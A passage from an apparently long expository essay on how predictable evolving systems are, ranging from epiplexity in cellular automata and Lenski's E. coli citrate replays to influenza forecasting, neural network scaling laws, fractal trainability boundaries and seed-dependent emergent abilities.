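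The theorem also requires infinitely many possible states, since a finite deterministic system eventually repeats itself. Whether it holds depends on the measure, too. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues only conjecture that it holds for logical depth as Bennett defined it, and they mention that his algorithm for producing deep strings may be a counterexample.

### Structure for an observer with limited computing power

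All of these measures assume that the observer has unlimited time to compute. Finzi and colleagues blame this assumption for the puzzle about AlphaZero, and propose a measure that depends on the observer's computing power. For each model of the data that runs within a given time limit, they add the model's length to the average number of bits needed to write out the data using the model. The length of the model with the smallest total is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures structure. The rest of that total measures how random the data look to an observer with that time limit.

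Researchers estimated epiplexity by training language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. They compared three rules with equally short specifications. The models quickly learned to predict Rule 15, which is regular and so has little structure to learn. They made no progress on Rule 30, whose output they could not distinguish from random. On Rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, which indicates a lot of learnable structure.

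In another experiment with Rule 54, one network had to give the final row directly, while another could work through the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and it initially acquired more structure as computing power increased. Finzi and colleagues think it was learning about the lasting patterns that move through the grid and what happens when they collide. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and the measured structure dropped sharply, probably because this network had found the simple rule and had enough computing power to apply it 48 times.

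This is the closest any of these models comes to Hänni's claim. An observer without enough computing power to run the rules may need a model much longer than the rules. Finzi and colleagues suspect there is no limit to how much longer it can be, but they haven't proved it. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they proved that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is a very modest lower bound.

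They also define emergence as a widening gap between two observers, one with less computing power than the other. Both need models of about the same length to predict a single step, but the weaker observer needs a longer model to predict many steps, and the difference grows without limit as the system gets larger. They haven't proved that the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, meets this definition, though they take the results for Rule 54 as evidence that some systems do. For data from the natural world, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure rather than less, because nobody has enough computing power to simulate the world from the laws of physics.

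### When the rules change as well

In the models so far, the base rules stay fixed. Namikawa and Hashimoto studied functional shifts, in which a changing sequence of functions acts on a symbol. In one example, the symbols are 0 and 1. The function $f$ swaps them, $g$ turns either of them into 0, and the two functions can come in any order. Since both functions turn 1 into 0, the sequence of symbols never has two 1s in a row.

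There are $2^n$ possible sequences of $n$ functions, which gives an entropy of one bit per step. There are fewer possible sequences of symbols, and their entropy is only $\log_2\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2}\approx 0.69$ bits per step. Namikawa and Hashimoto proved that the entropy of the symbols never exceeds that of the functions.

They got the opposite result when they looked at computation instead. They constructed a case where a program can list every finite run of functions that can occur, but no program can list every finite run of symbols. So whether changing rules produce behaviour more complex than the changes depends on how one measures complexity.

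A run of symbols counts as possible only if an infinite history could have led up to it, and in this construction such a history exists only if a certain Turing machine never halts. Namikawa and Hashimoto call a functional shift self-modifying if a local code translates the functions into the symbols and back. In such a system, a program that lists the runs of functions could use the code to list the runs of symbols, so the uncomputable case can't arise.

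In *Biological arrow of time*, Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024) offer, as a conjecture, a more ambitious account of changing rules. They begin with a puzzle from Goldenfeld and the microbiologist Carl Woese. If the rules of evolution themselves evolve, there must be further rules governing that change, and rules governing those rules, without end.

They suggest that organisms come to store large-scale patterns in their small components, as genes store information about bodies. Any such code can express only some of what is possible in the environment, which creates a tension. A major transition, such as the origin of the genetic code or of human language, relieves this tension by introducing a code that can express more. They compare this to Gödel's theorem, since adding axioms to a theory always leaves some truths unprovable.

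The puzzle about endless rules has a simpler answer, at least for systems on a computer, because a fixed interpreter like Cook and Reckhow's can run all the changing rules. The comparison with Gödel is also loose, because a simulation of the underlying chemistry could pass through a major transition without new axioms. The conjecture is more interesting as a claim about observers, because it would imply that someone who has worked out one code may have to start again when the next one appears.

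### Stating the possibilities in advance

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that no law entails the evolution of life. Physicists begin by choosing the quantities that matter, such as positions and momenta. All the possible values of these quantities make up the *phase space*, and the laws of motion describe paths through it. In evolution, the quantities that matter are organs, functions and niches, and new ones keep appearing. Nobody can write equations for them without being able to list them in advance.

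Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac of air and water that lets a fish float at a steady depth. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. They say the swim bladder would "enable" this rather than cause it. They also say nobody could name all the new uses that evolution might find for human body parts in the next three million years.

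They argue that the space of all arrangements of atoms is the wrong space for biology, even though it already includes every possible swim bladder. They accept that physics can explain how an existing heart works, but it treats the heart's pumping and its noise alike. Only pumping helps to keep the animal alive, and that makes it the heart's function. They add that the universe is too small and young to try everything. Even if all its particles did nothing else, making every possible protein of 200 amino acids would take $10^{39}$ times its lifetime. Which proteins exist therefore depends on history.

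We think this is a good account of what a biologist would need to know, but it doesn't establish that no law entails evolution. If atoms follow fixed laws, then those laws, the starting state and any random events determine which organs will appear, even if nobody has a word for them yet. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022), which later states a similar view, treats the growing diversity of life as a hint, but not yet proof, that the phase space has expanded.

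*The "Hard Problem" of Life* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion, that living systems can't be following fixed laws, because fixed deterministic laws allow only a vanishingly small share of all conceivable histories. But the laws only have to allow the one history that actually happens, and a short, fixed set of rules can produce a very elaborate history.

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, accepts a fixed microscopic space and asks what could still be impossible to state in advance. A coarse-graining sorts the states of this space into groups. This raises the questions of whether someone could list every grouping that might ever be needed, and whether they could tell which ones *will* be needed.

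For a finite deterministic system, it is possible in principle to list every way of grouping the states and to follow the system until it repeats. Ten states, for example, can be grouped in 115,975 ways. For an infinite system, no list can include every grouping, though Palessandro points out that most of them would have no apparent physical meaning.

Palessandro then constructs a system in which the list is easy to give but the second task is impossible. It has one visible bit, which an observer wants to predict, and an endless row of hidden bits. At each step, a mechanism may copy one of the hidden bits into the visible one. If it copies them in order, the observer knows when each bit will matter. But suppose the mechanism runs all possible programs side by side, and copies the $n$th hidden bit when the $n$th program halts. The $n$th bit will then matter only if that program halts, so no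 algorithm can decide for every bit whether it will ever matter.

So a fixed microscopic space doesn't guarantee that anyone can foresee which concepts they will need. But the concepts in this model are very simple, since each is the value of one bit. With swim bladders, the hard part is finding the right grouping of states. Even with only 100 states, there are more than $10^{115}$ ways to group them, and a complete list wouldn't help anyone find a useful one.

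Some of evolution's products are easier to anticipate. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved very similar camera-like eyes. Someone who understood lenses could have listed such an eye as a possibility before any animal had one.

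## Evolution replayed, compared and forecast

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the distant past and letting evolution run again, which he called replaying life's tape. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would reappear, even in a million replays, and regretted that nobody could do the experiment. Biologists have since done it many times on a small scale, mostly with microbes.

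Gould called the way history shapes outcomes "contingency", but he used the word loosely. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), Zachary Blount, Richard Lenski and Jonathan Losos point out that he described replaying evolution in two ways, either restarting it from exactly the same conditions or making a tiny change first. The philosopher John Beatty identified two corresponding meanings of contingency. An outcome can be contingent because identical starts can lead to different results, or because it depends on earlier events that didn't have to happen.

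Chance and dependence on earlier events have nearly opposite consequences for a forecaster. Chance mutations can send identical populations in different directions, and knowing the past doesn't help predict the next mutation. But if later outcomes depend on earlier events, knowing those events can improve the forecast. Most real cases involve both. A mutation happens by chance, stays in the genome, and changes which later mutations are useful.

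A replay that repeated every chance event would produce the same history, so experimenters keep the ancestor and the surroundings the same and leave the mutations to chance. The ancestor and surroundings are then an incomplete specification, and agreement between replays measures how much of the outcome they determine. Replays can agree on an outcome that nobody could have worked out in advance. If twelve populations all evolve larger cells, a thirteenth probably will too, even if nobody knows why.

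### The case for convergence

Gould's best-known opponent, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, points to convergence, in which lineages independently arrive at similar results. Conway Morris (2010) argues in *Evolution* that convergence is so common, from molecules to societies, that evolution has "surprisingly few choices".

He gives many examples. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that includes birds. Some dinoflagellates, which are single-celled organisms, have an eye built like a camera. Another dinoflagellate, which lives in the guts of worms, has come to resemble a tapeworm, with attachment structures and segments that break off. Some bacteria build compartments whose protein shells closely resemble those of viruses.

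Conway Morris also argues that the great steps in evolution were less improbable than they look, because the parts already existed. Sponges have no nerves, for instance, but they have many of the proteins that nerve cells in other animals use to receive signals. He thinks something very like a human was bound to evolve.

The examples are real, but a list of them can't show how often convergence happens. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, and nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions without evolving them. Blount and colleagues add that one could as easily list animals with no counterpart elsewhere, such as elephants, chameleons and the platypus. The existing parts also support Conway Morris less than he suggests. They explain how a nervous system could evolve, but all animals inherited them from the same ancestors. If those ancestors had them by luck,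 every later convergence that relied on them depended on that luck too.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

A laboratory experiment supplies the missing count of failures. In February 1988 Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Each lives in a flask of broth with a little glucose as food. Every day someone moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so the researchers can revive them to compare them with their descendants or to restart evolution from that point.

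The experiment is still running. It had passed 82,000 generations when Jeffrey Barrick, who now leads it, brought it back to Michigan State University after three years in Texas, according to the university's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025).

All twelve populations grow much faster than the ancestor and have larger cells. Mutations have spread in many of the same genes across the populations, but the mutations themselves are rarely identical. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, mostly through defects in DNA repair. In many flasks, two or more types of bacteria have coexisted for long periods, whereas Lenski's group had expected each improved type to drive its competitors extinct.

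The higher mutation rates matter for our question because the populations acquired them and they affect how the populations evolve afterwards. These populations are therefore self-modifying in a fairly strong sense, even though the chemistry and the daily routine stay the same.

### A curve that predicted later generations

To measure fitness, the researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain and let them compete for several days. Fitness is the ratio of their growth rates, so bacteria with a fitness of 1.7 double 1.7 times for every doubling of the reference strain.

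Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two formulas to the first 50,000 generations. If $t$ is the number of generations and $w$ is average fitness relative to the ancestor, the formulas are

$$w = 1+\frac{0.7007\,t}{t+4431} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w=(0.00515\,t+1)^{0.0950}.$$

Under the first formula, $w$ can never exceed 1.7007, while under the second, a power law, it keeps rising forever at a falling rate. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) tested both formulas with more than 1,100 new competitions in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*.

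| Generations | Measured gain in fitness | Power law | Formula with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Only the second row is a real forecast, because Wiser's group fitted the formulas to data up to generation 50,000. The power law's prediction there was too low, but by no more than chance could explain. The formula with a ceiling was clearly wrong. The power law also doesn't give absurd results further ahead. It predicts a fitness of roughly 2.25 after a million generations, which would take about 400 years.

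Wiser and colleagues also derived the power law from a model based mainly on two effects that researchers have observed in the flasks. Bacteria with different useful mutations compete with one another, and a useful mutation helps less when the bacteria are already fit. The model predicted that populations with high mutation rates would improve faster, and they did. So average fitness remained predictable even when some populations changed how they mutate. Average fitness behaves rather like a successful coarse-graining of a cellular automaton, in which a summary of the system follows a simple rule of its own.

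But the summary leaves out which mutation comes next. The test also covered only nine of the twelve populations, because the standard competitions no longer worked for the other three, including the one whose evolution had been most surprising. The results may also depend on how researchers measure fitness. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, found that common definitions of fitness can rank the same mutants differently and can even make interactions between mutations seem to appear or vanish.

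### Growth on citrate

The broth has always contained citrate, the acid in orange juice, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* can feed on citrate only when there is no oxygen, because when oxygen is present it doesn't make the protein that carries citrate into the cell. Biologists treat this limit as part of what defines the species.

In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one flask was much cloudier than the others. Its bacteria had evolved to eat citrate in the presence of oxygen, which gave them far more food. The first weak citrate-eaters had appeared around generation 31,000. None of the other eleven populations has evolved this ability, as Minnich and Hovde (2025) noted in their letter *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*.

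This population may have got, by luck, one extremely rare mutation that any of the twelve could have had at any time. Or earlier mutations may have made the change possible. If the first explanation is right, replays from early samples should succeed about as often as replays from late ones.

Blount describes in American Scientist (2017) how he spent most of three years reviving bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and running evolution again thousands of times. He tested more than 40 trillion cells, and growth on citrate evolved again 17 times. All 17 cases came from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later, so something had happened by then that raised the chances. The chances were still tiny, at fewer than one success for every 2 trillion cells.

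Blount, Erik Quandt and others then worked out most of what had happened:

1. Early on, a mutation let some cells eat glucose faster, but they leaked acetate, the acid in vinegar.
2. Just before generation 20,000, a mutant appeared that switched to eating the leaked acetate sooner.
3. A few thousand generations later, one of its descendants acquired a mutation that made it an acetate specialist. Another mutation later made some of the specialists better still.
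4. At around generation 31,000, one of these specialists accidentally copied a stretch of its DNA. The copying placed the gene for the citrate carrier next to a genetic switch that is on when there is oxygen.
5. Further mutations improved growth on citrate until the citrate-eaters took over the flask.

Cells process citrate and acetate through the same chemical pathway, so the acetate specialists were equipped to process citrate before they could take it in. When the researchers removed the last of the acetate mutations from early citrate-eaters, access to citrate made the cells sick. Some of the other eleven populations had one or two of the three acetate mutations, but none had all three.

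Whether eating citrate helped the bacteria also depended on when it evolved. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that it would have helped the original ancestor slightly, but that in the early generations any citrate-eater would have lost to bacteria with much more useful glucose mutations. Those mutations then made eating citrate harmful, and it became slightly useful again only after the acetate mutations.

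This would have been hard to foresee even from the ancestor's complete genome. It would have required knowing how a series of mutations would interact, and that the bacteria would leak a substance that became a new source of food. Whether each mutation was useful when it arose did not depend on whether it would later help with citrate.

### Does the citrate case matter?

Conway Morris accepts that the mutations were a matter of luck but calls the result "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can live on citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes acquire the ability by picking up small loops of DNA called plasmids. That is a good reason to expect that some microbe, somewhere, will eat citrate, but it doesn't help predict whether a particular flask will turn cloudy in the next ten years. Conway Morris and Gould often disagree because Conway Morris is asking about broad outcomes and Gould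 about specific ones.

Scott Minnich, Carolyn Hovde and colleagues raised another objection in 2016. They grew ordinary *E. coli* with plenty of citrate and little or no other food, and obtained 46 citrate-eating mutants, some within about a dozen generations. They concluded that the conditions in Lenski's flasks had made the change rare. We think they showed that the outcome depends less on history when selection for citrate use is strong and steady. Their result doesn't contradict the replays, which compared early and late bacteria under the same conditions. How much history matters therefore depends on the conditions as well as the trait, so no one can predict it from the genome alone.

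Robert Woods and colleagues used replays to study another of the flasks. Early in the experiment, it contained two competing lineages, and the one that later won was less fit at the time, so a forecast based on fitness would have been wrong. But when the researchers reran evolution from the frozen samples, the less fit lineage tended to win again, because its combination of mutations left more room for large improvements. The outcome was therefore to some extent predictable for anyone who knew how the mutations interacted.

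### Giving populations different pasts

In the twelve flasks, populations' histories diverge by chance under constant conditions. In another kind of experiment, researchers first let populations develop different histories, then move them all to the same new environment to see whether the differences last.

Michael Travisano and colleagues took one bacterium from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They started three new populations from each bacterium, 36 in all, and fed them a different sugar, maltose. At first some populations did much better on maltose than others. After 1,000 generations, they had nearly the same fitness.

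Several later experiments had similar results for fitness, though traces of the earlier history often remained in the genes. In others, history had a stronger effect. For example, two closely related strains of a virus that infects bacteria differed greatly in how much they could still improve. Blount and colleagues conclude that selection is less able to make populations converge if they have been separated for longer or have lived in more dissimilar environments.

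Budding yeast, which bakers use, and fission yeast separated hundreds of millions of years ago but still share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes. In *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026) grew fission yeast under the same conditions as an earlier experiment with budding yeast, to compare how the two adapt. They started 15 populations, lost five to contamination and pipetting errors, and followed the other ten for 10,000 generations.

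All ten became fitter. Five had mutations in or near the same gene, *pyk1*, which affects how cells use sugar, and seven became more sensitive to hydrogen peroxide. But the genes that changed most often in budding yeast were different. Fission yeast also gained less fitness than budding yeast, although it started out less fit in this environment. Less fit populations improve faster in most experiments, so a forecast based on that pattern would have been wrong.

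Some of this difference came from the choice of laboratory strain, not from the species' long separation. The budding yeast in the earlier experiment had a defective gene that made a toxic substance build up in its cells, and many of its most useful mutations relieved this problem. The fission yeast didn't have the defect.

### Evolution inside a computer

Digital organisms, unlike bacteria, come with a complete specification. In Avida, a piece of research software, short pieces of code copy themselves and compete for processor time. Copying errors serve as mutations. Experimenters can reward any organism that performs a certain logical operation by letting it run faster.

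In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues started 50 Avida populations from the same ancestor, which could copy itself but could not perform any logic operations. The most complex operation they rewarded was comparing two binary numbers digit by digit and reporting where they match. It evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. The mutations that led to it differed between populations, and some were harmful when they first appeared. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only this operation and none of the simpler ones, and it never evolved.

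The code, the ancestor and the random seed fully determine each Avida run, so anyone who has all three can reproduce the same organisms. But nobody knew how to tell which 23 seeds would succeed without running them. Without the seed, the best available forecast is the 46% success rate, which also comes from running the program many times. Comparing the two sets of runs is more informative because it gives an explanation that applies to new cases: complex abilities evolve more easily when the simpler ones they build on are useful in themselves.

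In the Avida runs, the experimenters chose in advance which operations to reward, so the runs can't test whether evolution will produce functions that nobody thought to list.

### Lizards, a woodpecker and a lemur

Natural populations let researchers compare the results of evolution over longer periods than laboratory experiments cover. Small lizards called anoles live on the large Caribbean islands of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. On each island, some kinds live near the ground and have long legs, while others live on twigs and have short legs and tails. In 1998 Losos and colleagues showed that a twig lizard is generally more closely related to the other kinds on its own island than to the very similar twig lizards on other islands, so nearly the same set of lizards evolved separately on each island.

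The islands are an unusually favourable case because their climates and habitats are similar and all the lizards started out as anoles. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, had much less similar ancestors, yet both dig grubs out of dead wood and eat them. A woodpecker does this with a hammering beak and a long, bristly tongue, and an aye-aye with chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. The methods differ because primates have no beaks and birds have no fingers they could use for this. Someone who predicted that an animal would evolve to eat grubs out of wood would have been right both times, but predicting how it would do so required knowing what its ancestors were like.

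New Zealand started with a different set of animals, which included no land mammals except bats. Kiwis, giant flightless moas and flightless parrots evolved there, along with a bat that spends much of its time on the ground. Few of these look like the animals that fill similar roles elsewhere.

Researchers can sometimes test how far a change in the distant past depended on earlier events. Joseph Thornton's group studied a protein that lets the cells of most vertebrates respond to the stress hormone cortisol. Its ancestor responded to several hormones. By comparing modern versions, the group inferred what the protein looked like between 450 and 420 million years ago, then made these ancient versions in the laboratory. Five mutations had narrowed the response to cortisol alone. But when the researchers put only those five into the older protein, it stopped responding to any hormone. To work,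 it also needed two other mutations, which had no effect on the response by themselves, and a third from even earlier. Further work found no other mutations that could have replaced those two.

The ancient sequences are inferred, so the case is less secure than the citrate replays. It does suggest that over tens of millions of years, as in those replays, a change with no visible effect can determine which later changes are possible. Blount suspects that such cases are common, but researchers have worked out the histories of few proteins in this much detail.

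### Forecasts made before the outcome

Repeatability is a weaker test than prediction. The anoles evolved in much the same way four times, but biologists noticed this afterwards, when they already knew which similarities to look for. A forecaster has to state in advance what will happen and which features count.

Influenza forecasters face this test every year. The virus evolves to escape people's immunity, and vaccine makers need many months to prepare. The World Health Organization therefore chooses vaccine strains twice a year, about half a year before each hemisphere's flu season. The results have varied widely. By official US estimates, the vaccine prevented about 60% of the illness it was aimed at in the winter of 2010–11 but only about 19% in 2014–15, when most of the viruses in the commonest group had changed since the choice of strain. (These figures don't measure forecasting skill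 alone, since a well-matched vaccine can also work poorly for other reasons.)

In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a mathematical model that estimates the fitness of circulating influenza strains from their mutations. In tests on past seasons, it correctly identified about nine in ten of the groups of strains that grew over the following year, and about three quarters of those that shrank. That is a good record, though the outcomes were already known when they built the model.

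In 2021 Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues asked whether it is possible to predict if a mutation spreading through the flu population will eventually take over. The best predictor was how common the mutation already was. This would be expected if selection played no part, since a mutation carried by 30% of viruses would then take over about 30% of the time. Several supposed signs of an advantage added little. It was still possible to choose a strain that would resemble next year's viruses fairly well, because a typical virus today is not very different from a typical one next year.

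These methods also apply only to strains that already exist. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus appeared in November 2021 with more than 30 changes to the protein that the vaccines targeted. It did not descend from Delta, then the dominant variant. Within weeks scientists could measure how fast it was spreading and predict that it would take over, but nobody had forecast its arrival.

The *E. coli* power law predicted well over 10,000 generations, or about four years, while flu forecasts struggle beyond a single year. Part of the reason is that the power law gives the average fitness of several populations, whereas choosing a vaccine requires knowing which strain will be common. Another is that Lenski's flasks get the same broth every day, while a successful flu strain leaves more people immune to it, which makes its success harder to repeat.

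### What accumulated history does to prediction

In their 2018 review, Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. They chose the studies for variety, and the experiments differed too much for a formal statistical summary, but two patterns stand out.

Populations are most alike in fitness, less alike in their traits, and least alike in their mutations. Many different mutations can have a similar effect on a trait, and different traits can be equally good for survival. Selection acts on these effects, so it can produce similar fitness in populations that have little else in common.

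This pattern concerns the level of detail at which people ask the question, and it would hold even if history never made anything harder to predict. But differences that the coarse description leaves out can matter as soon as conditions change. For example, populations that do equally well on glucose often do very differently on other foods.

The second pattern is that closely related populations evolve in similar ways more often than distant relatives do, and when relatives converge, they are more likely to use the same genes. Laboratory studies tentatively support this, since populations with the same ancestor tend to give more similar results than populations with different ancestors. In nature, though, relatives also tend to live in similar ways, so shared surroundings may explain some of the similarity.

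This is evidence that studying one lineage tells people less about another as the two move apart, not that evolution becomes less predictable as it goes on. History can make it easier to predict a single lineage from its present state. Before generation 20,000, nothing in the citrate population made the later change likely. Once weak citrate-eaters existed, any mutation that improved them was useful, and selection could be relied on to favour it. By then, the current genome was a better guide to the outcome than the ancestor's. Someone who keeps studying the population as it evolves can therefore predict its future much better than someone who has only the original specification.

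The pattern also concerns how far lineages have diverged, not how much structure they have built. Two parasites can grow more different while both lose genes. To test whether added structure makes prediction harder, researchers would need to compare lineages that have diverged equally but gained different amounts of structure. They would also need a measure of structure, and the formal models of open-ended evolution do not provide an agreed one.

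The experiments are also very short. Twelve populations over 82,000 generations make just under a million population-generations. If an innovation happens on average once every 100 million generations in a flask like Lenski's, the chance that it has appeared even once so far is about 1%. But 100 million generations take only about 41,000 years at the flasks' pace, and life has existed for at least 3.5 billion years. The most important events in evolution could easily be too rare for any laboratory to observe. The experiments also leave out much of what may have made those events possible, because the flasks have no sex, immigration, predators or changes in the broth.

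The largest steps in evolution may have happened only once, leaving nothing to compare. Mitochondria, found in the cells of almost all animals, plants and fungi, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Conway Morris accepts that current evidence points to a single origin, but suggests that separate origins may since have become impossible to tell apart. If mitochondria did originate only once, no one can tell from that case alone whether their origin was nearly inevitable or a very unlikely accident.

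## Neural networks trained repeatedly from the same specification

Anyone who has the code, the data and the seed can train a neural network again and get the same weights, provided the chips add numbers in a fixed order, because the order affects rounding errors. The code, data and seed therefore specify the finished network completely if the data exist before the run, which isn't so for models that train on their own output. Nobody can replay the history of life, as Gould imagined, but researchers can do something similar with a network by changing only the seed, which keeps the rules and surroundings the same but changes the luck.

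Before a training run starts, people may want to predict the network's average error, which tasks it will be able to do, and how it will behave in situations unlike its training. They have had the most success predicting average error.

### Average error

For a language model, the loss is low if the network gave high probabilities to the words that actually came next. The loss at the end of training tends to follow a *scaling law*:

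$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and $A$ and $\alpha$ determine how large the rest of the loss is and how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Nobody knows how to calculate these constants from the code and data, so researchers train a series of small networks, fit the curve to their losses, and extend it to larger networks.

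*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) has an example that one can check with a calculator. It concerns networks that generate video of driving, and uses the size of the network in place of compute. If $N$ is the number of weights in millions, the fitted curve is

$$L(N)=0.0596+0.1042\,N^{-0.2126}.$$

For a network with 447.3 million weights, $N^{-0.2126}$ is about 0.273, so the formula gives a loss of about 0.0880. The measured loss was 0.0886. The error is only 0.7%, but the formula predicts a loss of 0.0886 for a network with about 410 million weights, which is 8% smaller. The researchers trained networks of up to 1.1 billion weights, so this example lies within their range. For 9 billion weights, the formula gives about 0.0746, which is a forecast beyond that range.

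Other groups have tested such forecasts on networks left out of the fit. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to small particle physics models and used it to predict five later ones, which used up to 113 times as much compute as any of the small ones. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports an average error of 0.15% for language models of up to 7 billion weights, including some trained on new mixtures of data. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) uses 245 runs from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. A power law fitted to the 221 smaller networks predicts the 24 larger ones with an average error of 1.34%.

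Some forecasts are less accurate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a typical error of about 8% for networks 2 to 20 times larger than those used to fit the forecast. Some of these training runs repeated the same text dozens of times.

The choice of formula matters more as the forecast reaches further. The usual formula for network size $N$ and amount of data $D$ adds a separate term for each:

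$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raised the sum of the last two terms to a power $k$, which lets size and data interact. On the group's own runs, the usual formula and the new one both had average errors below 1% inside the fitted range. On three much larger runs, the usual formula was off by 5.2% and the new one by 0.7%. When the group fitted the formulas to only the runs that used the least compute, the errors on the larger runs rose to 14.6% and 1.2%. Similarly, the difference between the two fitness curves for Lenski's bacteria became clear in later generations. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve itself.

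Early scaling laws also led to bad recommendations. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers should increase the size of a network much faster than the amount of training data. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that both should grow at the same rate, which meant developers had been training their language models on too little data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as which weights to count and how to adjust the training settings.

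Lourie and Cho's group found that the settings matter most in small networks. With networks of 4 to 34 million weights, they saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The share of randomly chosen settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. In this respect larger networks are easier to predict, although they acquire more structure.

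### Settings that make training fail

A scaling law describes training runs that succeed. If the step size $\eta$ is too large, each update overshoots and the loss may grow without limit. One might expect a simple border between settings that succeed and those that fail.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a tiny network repeatedly with slightly different settings, such as the step sizes for its two layers, and mapped where training succeeded. The border between success and failure was a fractal, with new detail at every magnification across more than ten powers of ten. The network had 16 neurons in its hidden layer and 272 weights, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025).

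A smooth border has a fractal dimension of 1, and one so crumpled that it nearly fills the area around it has a dimension close to 2. Sohl-Dickstein measured dimensions $d$ between 1.17 and 1.98. If the settings are known only to within $\varepsilon$, the share of settings too close to the border for their outcome to be predicted is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-d}$. With a smooth border, knowing the settings 1,000 times more precisely makes this share 1,000 times smaller. With $d=1.55$, it becomes only about 22 times smaller, and with $d=1.98$ it hardly changes.

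*Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) later produced such borders without a neural network, by adding a cosine ripple to simple loss functions. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* extended the search to small transformers, the type of network used in language models, and found fractal-like borders there too.

This is a clear case of a short specification whose outcome is hard to predict. But it has limited practical importance, because engineers can choose settings far from the border, where small changes make little difference.

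### Particular abilities

The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, but people usually care about something narrower, such as whether a model can do long addition. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, analysed existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes as the loss falls. Task performance closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

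A network's loss still helps predict its ability. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, networks trained in different ways fell on a single curve relating loss to ability. But researchers have to measure that curve before they can use it, and it may bend at losses that no network has reached.

Abilities that appear suddenly are the hardest to forecast. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones, and called them emergent. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of these jumps were a "mirage" created by how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a test requires all ten digits of an answer to be correct, and a network gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The network then passes with probability $p^{10}$. If $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to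 0.95 as networks get larger, the pass rate rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A researcher who had scored individual digits would have been able to predict this jump.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point out that a few abilities still jumped under Schaeffer's smoother scores, and they propose a different explanation, based on chance. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one network of each size may therefore see a sudden jump, which may occur at a different size with another seed.

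The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail score with a continuous one, so the scoring hadn't created them. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where some networks suddenly managed the longer sums that networks with fewer layers never did. But most seeds succeeded only in networks well above that size.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. Training them from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they replaced the weights in each model's last layers with random numbers and continued training on a mix of news articles and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the seeds for the model with half a billion weights split into two groups. Some scored close to 0% because the model didn't answer in the required format, and others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. The model with 1.5 billion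 weights scored about 25% or more with every seed. These results show more about whether the models learned the format than about what they knew. The training loss varied smoothly around a single value across seeds, so forecasters could not have used it to detect the two groups.

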